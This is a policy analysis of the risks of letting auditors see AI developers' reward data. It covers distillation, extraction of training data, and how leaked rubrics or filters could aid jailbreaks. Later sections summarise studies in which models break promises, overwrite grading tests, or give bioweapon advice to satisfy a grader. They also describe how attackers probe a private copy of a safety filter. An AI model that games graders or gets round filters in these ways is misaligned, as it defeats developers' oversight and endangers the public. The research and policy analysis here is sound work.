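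The formula treats all comparisons alike, which makes the case for access look stronger than it is. Malik and her co-authors found that Skywork's data helped reward models most with safety and staying on topic, while Tülu's helped with factual accuracy, and that combining the two worked better than using either alone. A private dataset would therefore be most valuable where it covers something the public ones lack, such as tax law or a rare programming language.

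Leaked reward data might also contain the preferences that give an assistant its particular manner. A rival can use public data to train a good model without making it resemble that assistant. But a rival mostly wants a good product, and it can learn much of the manner from the assistant's own answers.

### Leaked rubrics and grader prompts

OpenAI has published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations about health with criteria that physicians wrote for judging the answers. Outsiders use it freely. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI summaries in Google's search results, applied HealthBench's grader prompt unchanged and checked the grader against 6,200 physician grades sampled from the 60,896 in HealthBench's own file. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses a companion set, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases built around clinicians' questions. HealthBench gives researchers a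 way to measure how useful such rubrics are in training, but OpenAI made it as a test, so its release does not show that the company would be comfortable releasing its training rubrics.

At Scale AI, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small Qwen model on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. They changed only the source of the reward:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
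|---|---|
| A language model's overall mark out of ten, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics by a language model working alone | 32.0% |
| Rubrics by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics by a language model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians' once the language model had a good answer to work from. So a rival without the leaked rubrics would still need some expert input, but it could ask its experts for answers instead of rubrics, and experts write answers in their ordinary work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) derived rubrics from existing expert writing, including academic papers and prize-winning fiction, by searching for criteria that separate the experts' text from a model's. Training a model on these rubrics greatly improved its writing.

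In a second medical experiment, reported in *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 7,034 medical questions from public preference datasets and had physicians choose the better of two answers to each. GPT-5.1 drafted a rubric for each question using the physicians' choice, and physicians then corrected the drafts. The 111 physicians worked a total of 632 hours at $24 an hour, which cost $15,173.

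On HealthBench's hardest questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights scored 5.2% before training, 21.2% after training on the draft rubrics and 22.9% after training on the corrected ones. Training on the drafts therefore achieved about 90% of the gain, but it achieved only about 60% on the full benchmark, so the corrections were worth making.

The same team then condensed the rubrics into 119 general principles, which GPT-5.1 used to write rubrics for another 16,872 public questions. A 30-billion-weight Qwen model trained on rubrics from these principles scored 33.4% on the hard questions, ahead of OpenAI's o3 at 31.6%. In October 2026 Tkachenko and colleagues reported that training a newer 9-billion-weight Qwen model on fully automatic rubrics raised its HealthBench score by a fifth, even though those rubrics agreed only modestly with the experts' rubrics.

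These results are strong for cheap data, but they come from a field with an unusually good public benchmark, and they do not show that open reward data yields a rival to today's best assistants. On a general test of difficult prompts, ClinAlign's 30-billion-weight model scored 74.6, well behind the 85.9 scored by o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

A rival with a leaked rubric would also need a language model to apply it, and the results of training depend heavily on which model it uses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave several graders the same medical rubrics and compared their verdicts with those of a panel of three leading models. GPT-5 agreed with the panel on 92.6% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83%, and a small Qwen model on 61.9%. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader in training, the trained model's HealthBench score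 peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger grader, the score kept rising to the end. OpenAI lets anyone download GPT-OSS-120B, so a rival could easily obtain a suitable grader.

However, the stronger grader did not fix the problems caused by a poor rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who worked without it preferred the untrained one. The trained model had learned to include more of what the criteria listed, and lost some accuracy and concision in doing so. This is the best evidence that carefully tested private rubrics could be worth more than public ones.

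A grader prompt that applies the same instructions to every question would help a rival much less than rubrics written for each question. When Gunjal and colleagues replaced their individual rubrics with one generic list, the trained model did worse, because the list missed what each question required.

A rival that wants expert rubrics can also buy them. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), advertises that developers of open models have adopted what the company built for the leading laboratories. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor hopes to win Chinese model developers as clients. Those developers would get access to similar experts, though not to another client's files.

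### Two leaks compared

Suppose one leak exposes a 50-line grader prompt for legal questions, and another exposes 10,000 legal questions with a rubric for each. Assume that lawyers need 40 hours to write and test the prompt, and two hours to write each rubric. Assume also that they earn the advertised $400 an hour, and that a rival hires them through a contractor that, like Mercor, pays them two thirds of what it charges.

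| | Grader prompt | 10,000 rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' time | 40 hours | 20,000 hours |
| Lawyers' pay | $16,000 | $8 million |
| Price to the developer | $24,000 | $12 million |

The rubrics save the rival 500 times as much labour as the prompt does. They also save time, since 100 lawyers working full time would need five weeks to write them. The prompt saves less than the figure in the table, because the rival would have to retest it with its own grading model.

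But the rival saves $12 million only if it would otherwise have written every rubric from scratch. In ClinAlign, physicians spent an average of 5.4 minutes per question, including the time to choose between the answers. At that pace, lawyers could produce 10,000 rubrics in about 900 hours, for roughly $540,000. Legal rubrics may need far more care, but if they took ten times as long, they would still cost $5.4 million, less than half the cost of writing them from scratch.

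A developer could object that the labour a rival saves understates the developer's loss, since a rival that catches up five weeks sooner may also take customers. It could also object that a thief who got everything the developer had bought in a year, perhaps $1 billion worth, would gain far more than from these 10,000 rubrics. Both points are fair, and the second shows that the loss depends heavily on how much is exposed. An auditor who saw 200 of the 10,000 rubrics could leak no more than 2% of the set, which would have cost $240,000 to write.

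## Whether distillation already gives rivals what a leak would

A leak of reward data does a developer little harm if rivals can learn the same things by querying its released assistant. Several Chinese companies reportedly query American assistants on a huge scale to train their own models, so supporters of access can argue that a leak by an auditor would give rivals little more. This argument is stronger for some kinds of reward data than for others.

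A rival can distil the policy by collecting the assistant's answers and training its own model to write similar ones. It can distil a grader by collecting scores and training a reward model to predict them. If a preference dataset leaks, the rival can copy the file. In the restaurant example, distilling the policy would show the rival that the assistant praises the user's courage, and distilling the grader would show that praise scores 1.6 and the warning 0.4. The leaked dataset would show the rater's original verdict.

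### Copying the answers

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its assistant, Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, with counts for five of them.

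| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

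These counts measure traffic, not how much the companies learned. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own, so part of the traffic served customers as well as training. Anthropic also has an interest in the subject, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation undermines them.

But other American sources describe the same pattern. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports a similar allegation by OpenAI against Moonshot. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) goes further, describing distillation as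 the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Beijing rejected the agencies' claims, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*.

A distilled model can be worth a great deal to its maker without matching the original. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models but can make similar ones and sell them for less, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also argued that the copied abilities might not last, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can substantially improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use, even with fewer exchanges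 than these companies collected.

Leaked reward data would let a rival that has already distilled Claude grade its own model's attempts. A model trained only on Claude's answers learns what Claude does well, but not how Claude's developer would grade the new model's own mistakes. With a good grader, the new model can also learn from its own attempts, and may surpass Claude.

### Using the assistant as a grader

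Some rivals have found a substitute for leaked reward data. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, making Claude "function as a reward model for reinforcement learning". Grading was one of several uses that made up DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, so the number of grades was smaller. According to the September report, Zhipu also used Claude to judge model outputs and to score and filter training data, and Xiaomi used it to judge the quality of certain answers.

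A rival that gives Claude a question, an answer and a rubric gets back Claude's opinion, not a copy of Anthropic's private reward model. Training has shaped that opinion, but it may differ from the scores used in training. Suppose the developer's reward model favours flattery. The finished assistant might flatter users and still mark down a flattering answer when given a rubric that penalizes flattery. For a rival that wants a good product, the assistant's verdict could be more useful than the faulty reward model's. An auditor would learn less from the assistant's verdict than from the reward model, because the fault is in the reward model.

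A rival that can use Claude as a judge, or download an open model that grades well, already has much of what a leaked general-purpose reward model would provide. It still lacks the developer's rubrics, and asking the developer's assistant for them may not help, because the assistant may never have seen the criteria used to score it. Carefully tested rubrics would therefore help a rival more than the model that applies them, unless that model is unusually good in some specialty or contains most of a valuable language model.

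To distill the private reward model, a rival would need its scores. Developers do not sell those, but an auditor might have them. If the auditor's notes leaked with scores for 500 pairs of answers, a rival could try to train on them, but it would probably get little from so few. In the OpenAI experiments by Gao and his co-authors, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Numerical scores carry more information than win-or-lose verdicts, so notes with fewer than 2,000 scored pairs might still help a rival. Still, leaked notes would give a rival far less than leaked weights, which it could use to score as many answers as it liked.

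### Reading rewards from probabilities

Sometimes a person can work out what a model's training rewarded without seeing any reward data. The method comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO.

They began with the usual aim of reward training, which is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let x be a prompt and y an answer. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the trained policy gives that answer, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the starting model gives it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that best achieves the aim is:

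π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, r(x,y). Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible answers to the prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Nobody can easily calculate Z(x), since it is a sum over every answer the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for two answers, A and B, to one prompt. Subtracting one reward from the other removes it:

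r(x,A) − r(x,B) = β log[π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)]

Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the admiring answer, A, about 148 times as probable as before and the warning, B, about 148 times less probable. The natural logarithms of these two ratios are about 5 and −5, so the reward gap is about 0.1 × 5 − 0.1 × (−5) = 1. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that gap into a modelled probability of about 0.73 that a rater would prefer A. Someone who had never seen a label could therefore infer that training favoured the admiring answer, and by how much.

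To do this, a rival needs the probabilities from both models. Companies that offer a model only as an online service seldom reveal the probability of an arbitrary answer or release the starting model. For many open models, anyone can download both versions. The result therefore applies more to open models than to Claude or ChatGPT.

The rival would also have to know β, a training setting. If it guessed 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would calculate a gap of 0.5 and a probability of 0.62. It would still rank the two answers correctly, but it could not compare answers to different prompts, because their Z(x) terms differ.

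A more serious difficulty is that the formula holds only if training reached its optimum. Real training may stop early, or go through several stages with different rewards. The calculation then gives the reward for which the finished policy would have been optimal, which may not be the reward the developer used. If the reward model strongly favoured admiration but training stopped before the policy had fully learned to admire, the calculated gap would be too small.

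Implicit rewards of this kind can also fail when the wording changes. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones trained on the same data. For one test, the researchers took statements that a model could agree or disagree with and wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers by hand. Both types of reward model learned to rank the agreeing answers higher every time. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the ordinary reward models still made no mistakes, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

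An implicit reward depends heavily on exact words, so making one phrase more probable can make another phrase with the same meaning less probable. In tests on new subjects, such as mathematics after training on general conversation, the implicit models did at least as well as the ordinary ones. Razin and colleagues used models of at most 8 billion weights and trained them specifically as reward models, so the results show a weakness in the method but not how badly it would work on a commercial assistant.

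A rival without access to probabilities can try to infer the reward from the text a model writes. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, did this with two very small models (70 million and 410 million weights). They trained each model to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then tried to reconstruct the reward by comparing the model's outputs before and after this training. The reconstructed reward models predicted people's judgements of toxicity with up to 85% accuracy, and new models trained on them performed comparably or better on toxicity tests.

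But the researchers already knew that the training targeted toxicity, so they could pair non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original one. A rival who didn't know the target could not have made these pairs. Joselowitz and colleagues also found that more than one reward function could explain the same behaviour. An outsider might correctly conclude that a model avoids insults but be unable to tell whether its developer rewarded kindness, penalized a list of words or penalized complaints from customers.

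### Training data that models repeat

Models sometimes reproduce their training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) studies this for "alignment data", which it defines as any material a developer selects to steer a model's behaviour or improve a particular skill. The study used models whose developers publish their training data, so the researchers could check the outputs against the originals.

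One of these was OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute trained on 939,000 example exchanges. The researchers had the 13-billion-parameter version generate a million texts and looked for the closest match to each in the training data. Almost none matched closely in wording, but when the researchers compared meaning instead, they found at least ten times as many matches. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic problem with the right answer and nearly the same working, but changed several of the wrong options. A standard test of wording would not have counted this as memorized, though a rival could train on it just as well.

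The researchers tested how useful the recovered material was by training one copy of OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights, on the original examples and another on about 930,000 recovered ones.

| Test | Score with original data | Score with recovered data |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 61.2 | 60.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 20.8 | 17.1 |
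| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 50.3 |
| Average of all eight tests | 50.9 | 49.7 |

The average fell by only about one point, but the model became much worse at following precise instructions. The researchers suspect that too few of the recovered examples dealt with that skill. They also used Gemini 2.5, a stronger model, to filter and process the recovered text, which may have improved that text.

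They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 57,000 mathematics problems, recovered the same number of problems from it, and trained a fresh copy on those. The copy did about as well as the first model on four mathematics tests. This surprised the researchers, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for its answers and does not directly teach it to repeat the questions. In another Qwen-based model, the probability of generating some training questions had risen from about 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000.

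This gives supporters of access good evidence that developers of open models have already revealed part of what they might want to protect, but it is weaker evidence about reward data. The example exchanges show what a good answer looks like, but not how a grader would score a bad one. The mathematics problems are closer to reward data, because the correct answer to each problem determines the reward. OLMo 2 was also trained on 378,000 preference comparisons, which the researchers did not try to recover. The losing answers in those comparisons would probably be harder to recover than the winning ones, since preference training makes the model less likely to produce them.

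Recovery was also uneven. Barbero and colleagues found that models were much more likely to repeat an example if similar ones had appeared earlier in training, or if it existed in several versions. A developer's most valuable examples may be unlike anything in public data, and these seem the least likely to be recovered. The method also does not work directly on closed models, because it requires control over the input format, which online services do not give their users. The researchers think a determined user might get round this.

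In late 2025, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, to reproduce a training document of about 14,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The document described the character and values that Anthropic wanted the model to have. Willison (2025) reports in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* that Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found no difference except one missing parenthesis.

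Consistency did not prove that the text was real, since a model can invent the same thing repeatedly. But Amanda Askell, whom The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude's character* describes as an ethicist at Anthropic, confirmed that it was based on a real document. She said the company had trained Claude on the document, including by supervised learning (training on examples). She added that the recovered versions were not always completely accurate, though most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document". *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reported that Anthropic published the full document the following month.

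This text most resembles a grader prompt among the four kinds of reward data, because it states in ordinary language what the developer wants. Askell did not mention whether Anthropic also used it to score answers. The episode shows that a closed model can reveal a long document from its training almost word for word, so refusing auditors does not guarantee that such a text will stay secret. But this is a single case, and nobody has shown the same for a set of private rubrics or preference labels. A policy may never have been exposed to its grader's instructions, in which case it could not repeat them.

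### What a complete file adds

A developer can reply that all these methods recover only part of the material, with errors, and often leave traces, whereas a leaked file is complete and exact. A distiller has to guess at the criteria and weights that a thief could read directly from 10,000 stolen rubrics, and cannot tell whether a gap in its copy reflects the developer's choice or a question it failed to ask. A leaked preference dataset would also contain the losing answers, including some that the finished assistant would refuse to write.

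Distillation can also alert the developer. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to look for unusual patterns of use and to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, so that the collected data is less useful. Defences sometimes stop an attempt. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, then Anthropic's best generally available model, after the model's safeguards interfered, and turned to models it considered less protected. By contrast, if a file leaked from an auditor's laptop, the developer might not find out for months, and could not degrade a copy a rival already had.

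This reply is convincing about completeness, but less so about detection. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic's counts cover only the campaigns that it noticed, and by the time it notices one, the rival may have stored millions of answers. A file stolen from an auditor would also go out of date, because it would show only what the developer rewarded at the time of the audit. A rival using distillation can switch to newer models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

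The companies most likely to use a stolen file are also the most likely to be distilling already. A competitor that obeys the terms of service would probably refuse stolen rubrics too. If a company has already collected 151 million exchanges, the developer loses only what the file adds to them. As an invented example, suppose a set of rubrics would save a new entrant $12 million, and a distiller could get two thirds of that benefit by other means. The developer should then count a leak to the distiller as a $4 million loss. No published experiment has measured the actual share. The $4 million figure would also be too low if the file appeared on a public website, where companies that do not distil might use it without knowing it was stolen.

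Opponents of access can also use the distillation argument. If rivals could recover all of an assistant's reward data by questioning it, auditors could too, and they would not need the files. The argument supports access only because rivals and auditors want different things. A rival wants a model that performs well on average, and the OLMo experiment came within about a point of that using imperfect copies. An auditor may be looking for a slight bias in a few thousand rows, which an imperfect copy could easily lose.

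Auditors and rivals also tend to care about different subjects. According to Anthropic, the distillation campaigns mainly targeted coding, reasoning and tool use. An auditor who suspects a model of flattery or concealment could start with the reward data for ordinary conversation, which these rivals appear to value less. Their interests overlap most in coding. An auditor might need to know whether training rewarded a model for passing coding tests by cheating, and a complete set of coding graders would be worth the most to a rival.

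## Whether knowing the reward criteria helps people jailbreak a model

Reward data could be dangerous if it helped people get harmful assistance from a model, even if it would save a rival little money. This worry covers four dangers, each of which depends on different files.

| Danger | Reward data it requires |
|---|---|
| An attacker learns which harmful requests training barely covered | The prompts in a preference dataset, or a full set of rubrics |
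| An attacker searches a copy of the grader for harmful answers that it wrongly approves | Reward model weights, or a grader prompt and the model that applies it |
| The files themselves contain dangerous information | Preference datasets that include harmful answers, or rubrics that list what such answers would contain |
| Text about graders enters the training data of later models and teaches them to please graders | Grader prompts and rubrics, once they are on the open web |

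### Gaps in refusal training

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by rewarding it for turning them down, but they cannot include every such request in training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that training can never cover all possible behaviour. Suppose a preference dataset has 20,000 rows about one dangerous subject and 30 about a neighbouring one. Anyone who could count the rows would know which subject to try first. A general grader prompt would not reveal this, because its instructions are the same for every question.

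Outsiders can also find gaps in a model's refusals by asking it questions. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) put 398 hazardous biology questions to 52 models, ten times each. Refusal rates differed by more than 90 percentage points, and nearly all the models shared a blind spot on one theme. The most permissive model answered 95% of the questions, and adding five more models raised the total only to 97.5%. For most of these questions, then, it would be easier to switch to a permissive model than to steal a stricter developer's refusal data.

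Stolen refusal data would be more useful against the best-guarded models. When Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models in July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied none of the answers, so an attacker would learn little by asking it directly. They did not attempt jailbreaks, so their results do not show how well its refusals would withstand them. Information about gaps in a model's refusals also goes out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, refused 45.5% of the hazardous questions in the first test and 73.5% in July.

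### A training grader and a deployed filter

The finished assistant can run without its reward model. But many developers run a filter on the live product, a separate model that blocks harmful requests and answers. A leaked filter would help an attacker more directly than a leaked reward model.

Someone with a copy of the reward model could search for harmful answers that it scores highly. The search might well succeed, since reward models tend to overrate answers unlike those in their training data. But the attacker would have to produce each harmful answer before scoring it, and would still need a way to make the policy write such answers. At most, the reward model's errors would hint at what the policy had learned wrongly.

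A copy of the live filter would let an attacker practise against it in private. Practising on the live product is risky because the developer may notice. If each attempt had a 5% chance of getting the account banned, the account would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of surviving 100 attempts. With a private copy, the attacker would run that risk only when using the finished attack. The law professor Peter Swire treats this as a central factor in his model of secrecy. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), the model has a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each attack.

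In 2025, Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, details of the company's safeguards, including the evaluation criteria and the filter's live scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the documents helped testers choose where to look and the scores helped them refine their attacks.

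OpenAI gave the British institute its internal policy on biological misuse and let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor for such misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the testers found some failures that would be much harder for malicious users to find without this access. Toward the end of the work, the testers set off many alarms while developing an attack that beat all the defences. OpenAI had turned off account bans for them, but a real attacker would probably have been banned.

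This is good evidence for keeping filters secret, but it does not show how much the written criteria contributed, because the testers were experts who also received the filter scores or the monitors' reasoning, along with versions of the models with safeguards removed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. If the enemy captures a cipher machine, the army then only has to change the key, which can be a short string of digits. It would have to replace every machine if security depended on keeping the design secret. A supporter of auditor access could argue by analogy that a safeguard is badly designed if it fails once people know its criteria.

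The analogy is weak because a learned safeguard has no key. Its behaviour depends on billions of weights, and anyone who has the weights can search them for flaws. To restore security, the developer has to retrain the safeguard or build another defence around it, instead of just changing a key. The retrained safeguard or new defence may have flaws of its own.

In the 2025 tests, conventional software flaws were easier to fix than weaknesses in model safeguards. When CAISI found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through repeated rounds of attack and repair between May and August. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found an attack, because blocking that attack alone would have left similar ones possible.

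Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warn against borrowing conclusions from computer security in this way. They argue that disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but that the effect of publishing AI research depends on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would discover the same thing anyway.

Part of Kerckhoffs's advice still applies. Developers should assume that attackers will eventually learn the written criteria, particularly since Claude has already recited a long training document to a user. A safeguard that works only while nobody has read a three-page grader prompt is a poor one. Developers should therefore build better safeguards, but that does not make it safe to publish the current filter's weights.

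### Dangerous material in the files

Some stolen reward data would be harmful even if nobody used it to attack a model. To train refusals, a developer may pair a refusal with a harmful answer and mark the refusal as better. A thief could get dangerous information by reading the harmful answer. Rubrics can contain similar information, because a grader may need to know which details would make an answer dangerous.

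*BioDisclose* (2026) tests how much hazardous biomedical detail models' answers contain, and specifies five such details for each of its 24 scenarios. Its release plan would make public the general scoring rubric, the instructions for human judges and sanitized descriptions of the scenarios. Only approved users who explain their purpose and agree not to redistribute the material could, where necessary, see unredacted high-risk prompts, operational details and the most severe answers. A developer could divide its refusal data in the same way.

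The law sometimes limits what anyone can share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons, or publish their results, may inadvertently violate national security laws or weapons treaties. Relevant data is also often classified.

Even so, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, helped Anthropic build a filter for conversations about such weapons. It wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed it to share them. Anthropic turned the list into a filter, ran it on hundreds of synthetic prompts and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked them. In this test, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, although it later flagged some harmless conversations about the news. The two organizations could check the filter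 without exchanging classified information or users' conversations.

### Grader text in future training data

Developers train models on text from the web, so a leaked grader prompt could become training data. Later models might then learn what graders reward and pursue that instead of what their developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how text about graders affects a model. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. Another copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents covered both parties because a model trained only on text about the grader might infer that its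 developers wanted the same thing.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a coding task, which it could complete only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewards task completion | Broke promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

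More reinforcement learning made the model far more responsive to what it read about the grader. But the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewards task completion did not noticeably raise that rate, while reading that the grader rewards honesty greatly lowered it. The effect of a leaked grader prompt would therefore depend on what the prompt rewards.

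The amount of text was also much larger than a leak would normally provide. In the standard set-up, each copy read about 9,200 documents, or roughly 20 million tokens. A 2,000-token grader prompt would have to appear 10,000 times to match that, and in ordinary training it would be mixed with far more unrelated text.

Later training can also weaken the effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well while defeating the purpose of the task. These documents raised the rate of reward hacking in a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller ones, from 4.1% to 7.2%, while documents describing a Claude that never reward hacks lowered it to 2.9%. Realistic further training removed nearly all the increase in the worst behaviour, such as overwriting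 the tests used to grade the model's code, though some milder effects remained.

The evidence that flawed rewards teach models to please graders is stronger than the evidence that leaked grader text does. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 tasks that they knew it could cheat on. In later tests, the model gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, yet it appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader. It learned this from being rewarded for cheating, and an auditor with the reward data might have caught those rewards. Developers can keep grader text off the web to guard against contamination, but withholding it from auditors too could leave flawed rewards in place.

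### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Both companies have publicly described much of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024, and the *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how a model should rank conflicting instructions and which harms it must never facilitate. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is free for anyone to copy and reuse. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to rank responses. The constitution therefore serves partly as a grader prompt.

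There appears to be no published evidence that either document made jailbreaks easier, and there is no good evidence that they didn't. A proper test would give the document to half of a group of testers and compare the two halves' success at jailbreaking the model, but nobody seems to have published one. Claude Opus 4.8's refusals in July 2026, six months after Anthropic released the constitution, show only that a model can refuse direct requests firmly when its principles are public.

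Even a reassuring result would be weak evidence about the risk of releasing exact graders. OpenAI calls its Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation" and says that it omits some internal policy distinctions. An attacker gains almost nothing from reading that an assistant should refuse to help with weapons, but the exact rubrics and their scores might reveal where training failed to enforce that rule. The companies also chose what to publish, and could leave out anything that looked dangerous.

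### What to keep from the public and what to show auditors

Developers have good reason to keep the public from seeing deployed filters and their scores, harmful answers in refusal data, and rubrics that list hazardous details. They have a weaker but reasonable case for withholding what refusal training covers, the weights of a current reward model, and exact grader prompts on dangerous subjects. A rubric for clear writing or frank financial advice would give an attacker little help.

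These reasons mostly do not apply to an auditor who has agreed to keep the material secret, and the details that would help an attacker find a flaw also help an auditor find it. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers information about live defences that was more useful for attacks than most reward data, and both companies used the testers' findings to strengthen their safeguards.

The exception is hazardous content that the audit does not need. An auditor investigating flattery has no use for harmful answers about pathogens, so the developer can remove them. If the audit concerns those answers, the developer can show them to a specialist with the necessary clearance. The auditor's findings may need stricter protection than the criteria, because a list of working attacks is more dangerous than the rubric that helped someone find them.

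## How much an auditor's access adds to the chance of a leak

Anyone who can read reward data can leak it. Employees, contractors, data vendors and cloud companies already handle this data, so the relevant figure is how much an auditor would add to the existing risk of a leak.

### How an auditor could cause a leak

An auditor might leak reward data through carelessness. Someone who has spent a week reading rubrics could describe one to a friend at a conference, or open the file on a train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, cites an experiment at 46 companies in which friendly hackers tried to collect sensitive information just by looking around and succeeded in 91% of attempts. Some evaluators already guard against careless leaks. METR (2026), for example, sorts what it knows into six confidentiality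 levels, mainly to prevent leaks in conversation and through its computer systems.

A spy might also bribe, threaten or deceive the auditor. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) points out that spies need not reveal whom they work for and can fit their story to the target's beliefs. They might tell someone who thinks the company is too secretive that copying a file would serve transparency. That story could work on an employee, but it might work even better on an auditor who chose the job because of that belief.

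Hackers could steal the data from the auditor's computers without the auditor's help. A small non-profit cannot afford a security team as large as a leading AI company's. Attackers have already used a credential stolen from a subcontractor to get into the US Office of Personnel Management, where they took tens of millions of records.

Finally, the auditor might go to work for a rival. They could then leak information without taking any files, because they would remember how the developer scores answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people who change jobs may not realize that something they know is proprietary.

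### Who already has access

None of these dangers is unique to auditors. The table compares auditors with the groups that already handle reward data, though arrangements differ between companies.

| Group | What they can usually see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Complete collections, for years | Rivals recruit them |
| Annotation contractors | Instructions and tasks for their own project | There are thousands of them, often working remotely |
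| Data vendors | Whole projects for several clients | One break-in can expose many clients |
| Cloud providers | The machines that store the files, though encryption may hide the contents | They hold a great deal in one place |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the audit covers, usually for weeks or months | They may have weaker security, and may work for several developers |

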